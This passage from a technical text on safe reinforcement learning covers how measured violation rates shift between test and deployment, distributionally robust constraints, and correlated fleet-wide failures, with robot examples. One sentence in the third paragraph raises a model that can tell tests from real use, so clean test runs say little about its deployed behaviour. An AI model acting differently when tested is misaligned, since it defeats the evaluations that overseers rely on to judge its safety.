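A violation rate is an average over starting conditions, so it can change even if the policy and the environment do not. If a robot has a 10% violation rate in one ward and zero elsewhere, and that ward's share of rounds rises from 10% to 50%, the overall rate rises from 1% to 5%. Setting a limit for each group protects against this, because the overall rate cannot exceed the highest group rate.

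The test can also differ from deployment by design. Prashant and Easwaran draw starting states uniformly during the first phase of training, and note that a designer can remove an unsafe starting state from the set. This improves the measured rate, but the improvement carries over to deployment only if the robot never starts from that state there either.

Dynamics change as brakes wear and batteries age. Users' behavior also changes, sometimes in response to the policy. If people learn that a robot always stops for them, they may step in front of it more often than people did in testing. And if a model can distinguish tests from real use, test runs without violations may be no evidence of how it will behave after deployment.

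A distributionally robust constraint requires the violation rate to stay within α for every distribution in a chosen set around the tested one:

max over Q in the set of Q(C > d) ≤ α.

The choice of set determines how much stricter the test must be. Let p be the violation rate under test conditions and α = 0.05.

| Allowed difference between test and deployment | Worst violation rate | Highest acceptable p | Clean runs for 95% confidence |
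|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | p | 5% | 59 |
| **The probability of any event differs by at most 3 percentage points** | p + 0.03 | 2% | 149 |
| **No event is more than three times as likely in deployment** | 3p | 1.7% | 179 |

These adjustments are modest, but they grow quickly for strict requirements. If α = 0.001, a difference of 0.1 percentage points uses up the whole allowance, so only a policy that never violates the constraint in test conditions could comply, and no finite number of runs can establish that. The limit on ratios remains usable at small α, but it assumes that everything that can happen in deployment could also have happened in the test. It therefore doesn't cover a new type of wheelchair that the robot's camera does not recognise.

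A designer can also build the uncertainty into the dynamics. The Bellman certificates described earlier already use the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data, and the designer can widen the set of probabilities considered to include future wear. But small changes accumulate over many steps. If each of 1,000 steps has a 0.01% chance of going differently than in the test, up to 9.5% of runs are affected. Training against the worst case at every step can therefore produce a policy too cautious to be useful.

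The guarantee depends on the size of the set, which the test data cannot determine. Differences between past sites or months are a reasonable starting point for choosing it. Operators should record starting conditions, transitions and violations in deployment, and test again when these move outside the range the set covers.

### Violations that come together

A fleet makes 1,000 trips a day with a violation rate of 1%, so it averages ten violations a day. If the trips are independent, the count will be 18 or fewer on 99% of days. If violations instead happen only when a shared map server fails, which it does on one day in 100, and every trip that day breaks the limit, the average is still ten a day. But there are 1,000 violations on each day the server fails and none on the other days.

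Shared faults can also make an ordinary test misleading. A tester who makes 1,000 trips on one day has a 99% chance of seeing no violations, and the binomial formula then gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate. Because only the days are independent, showing at the same confidence level that such failures occur on at most 1% of days takes 299 days without one. The AISI runs described earlier had a milder form of this problem.

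Much weaker dependence still matters in a large fleet. If the correlation between violations on any two trips on the same day is 0.01, the standard deviation of the daily count rises from 3.1 to 10.4. A simple check for dependence is the variance of the daily count divided by its mean, which should be close to 1 for rare independent violations and is about 11 here. A rare fault like the server failure will not affect this ratio until it happens.

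Agents can also create dependence by reacting to one another. Basak and Shapiro extended their model to a market in which some investors have a limit on their probability of loss. As the market falls, these investors buy risky assets to try to finish above their floor, which raises market volatility. In rising markets, they reduce it. Testing one investor in a market that does not respond to that investor's trades would miss this effect. Similarly, a fleet of robots that each passed a test alone could all divert into the same corridor to avoid a delay.

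An operator who cares about the worst day can define the trajectory as a whole day of the fleet's operation and limit the probability of, for example, more than 30 violations. A simulator can provide many such days, but only if it includes the fleet's shared faults and interactions. Real operation provides one observation per day. Meanwhile, the operator can reduce the damage by releasing updates to a few robots at a time and stopping the fleet after a set number of violations. Staggered updates slow down improvements, and an automatic stop will sometimes halt the fleet when the violations are only due to chance. If trips were independent, the fleet would exceed 18 violations in a day about twice a year and would almost never exceed 30.
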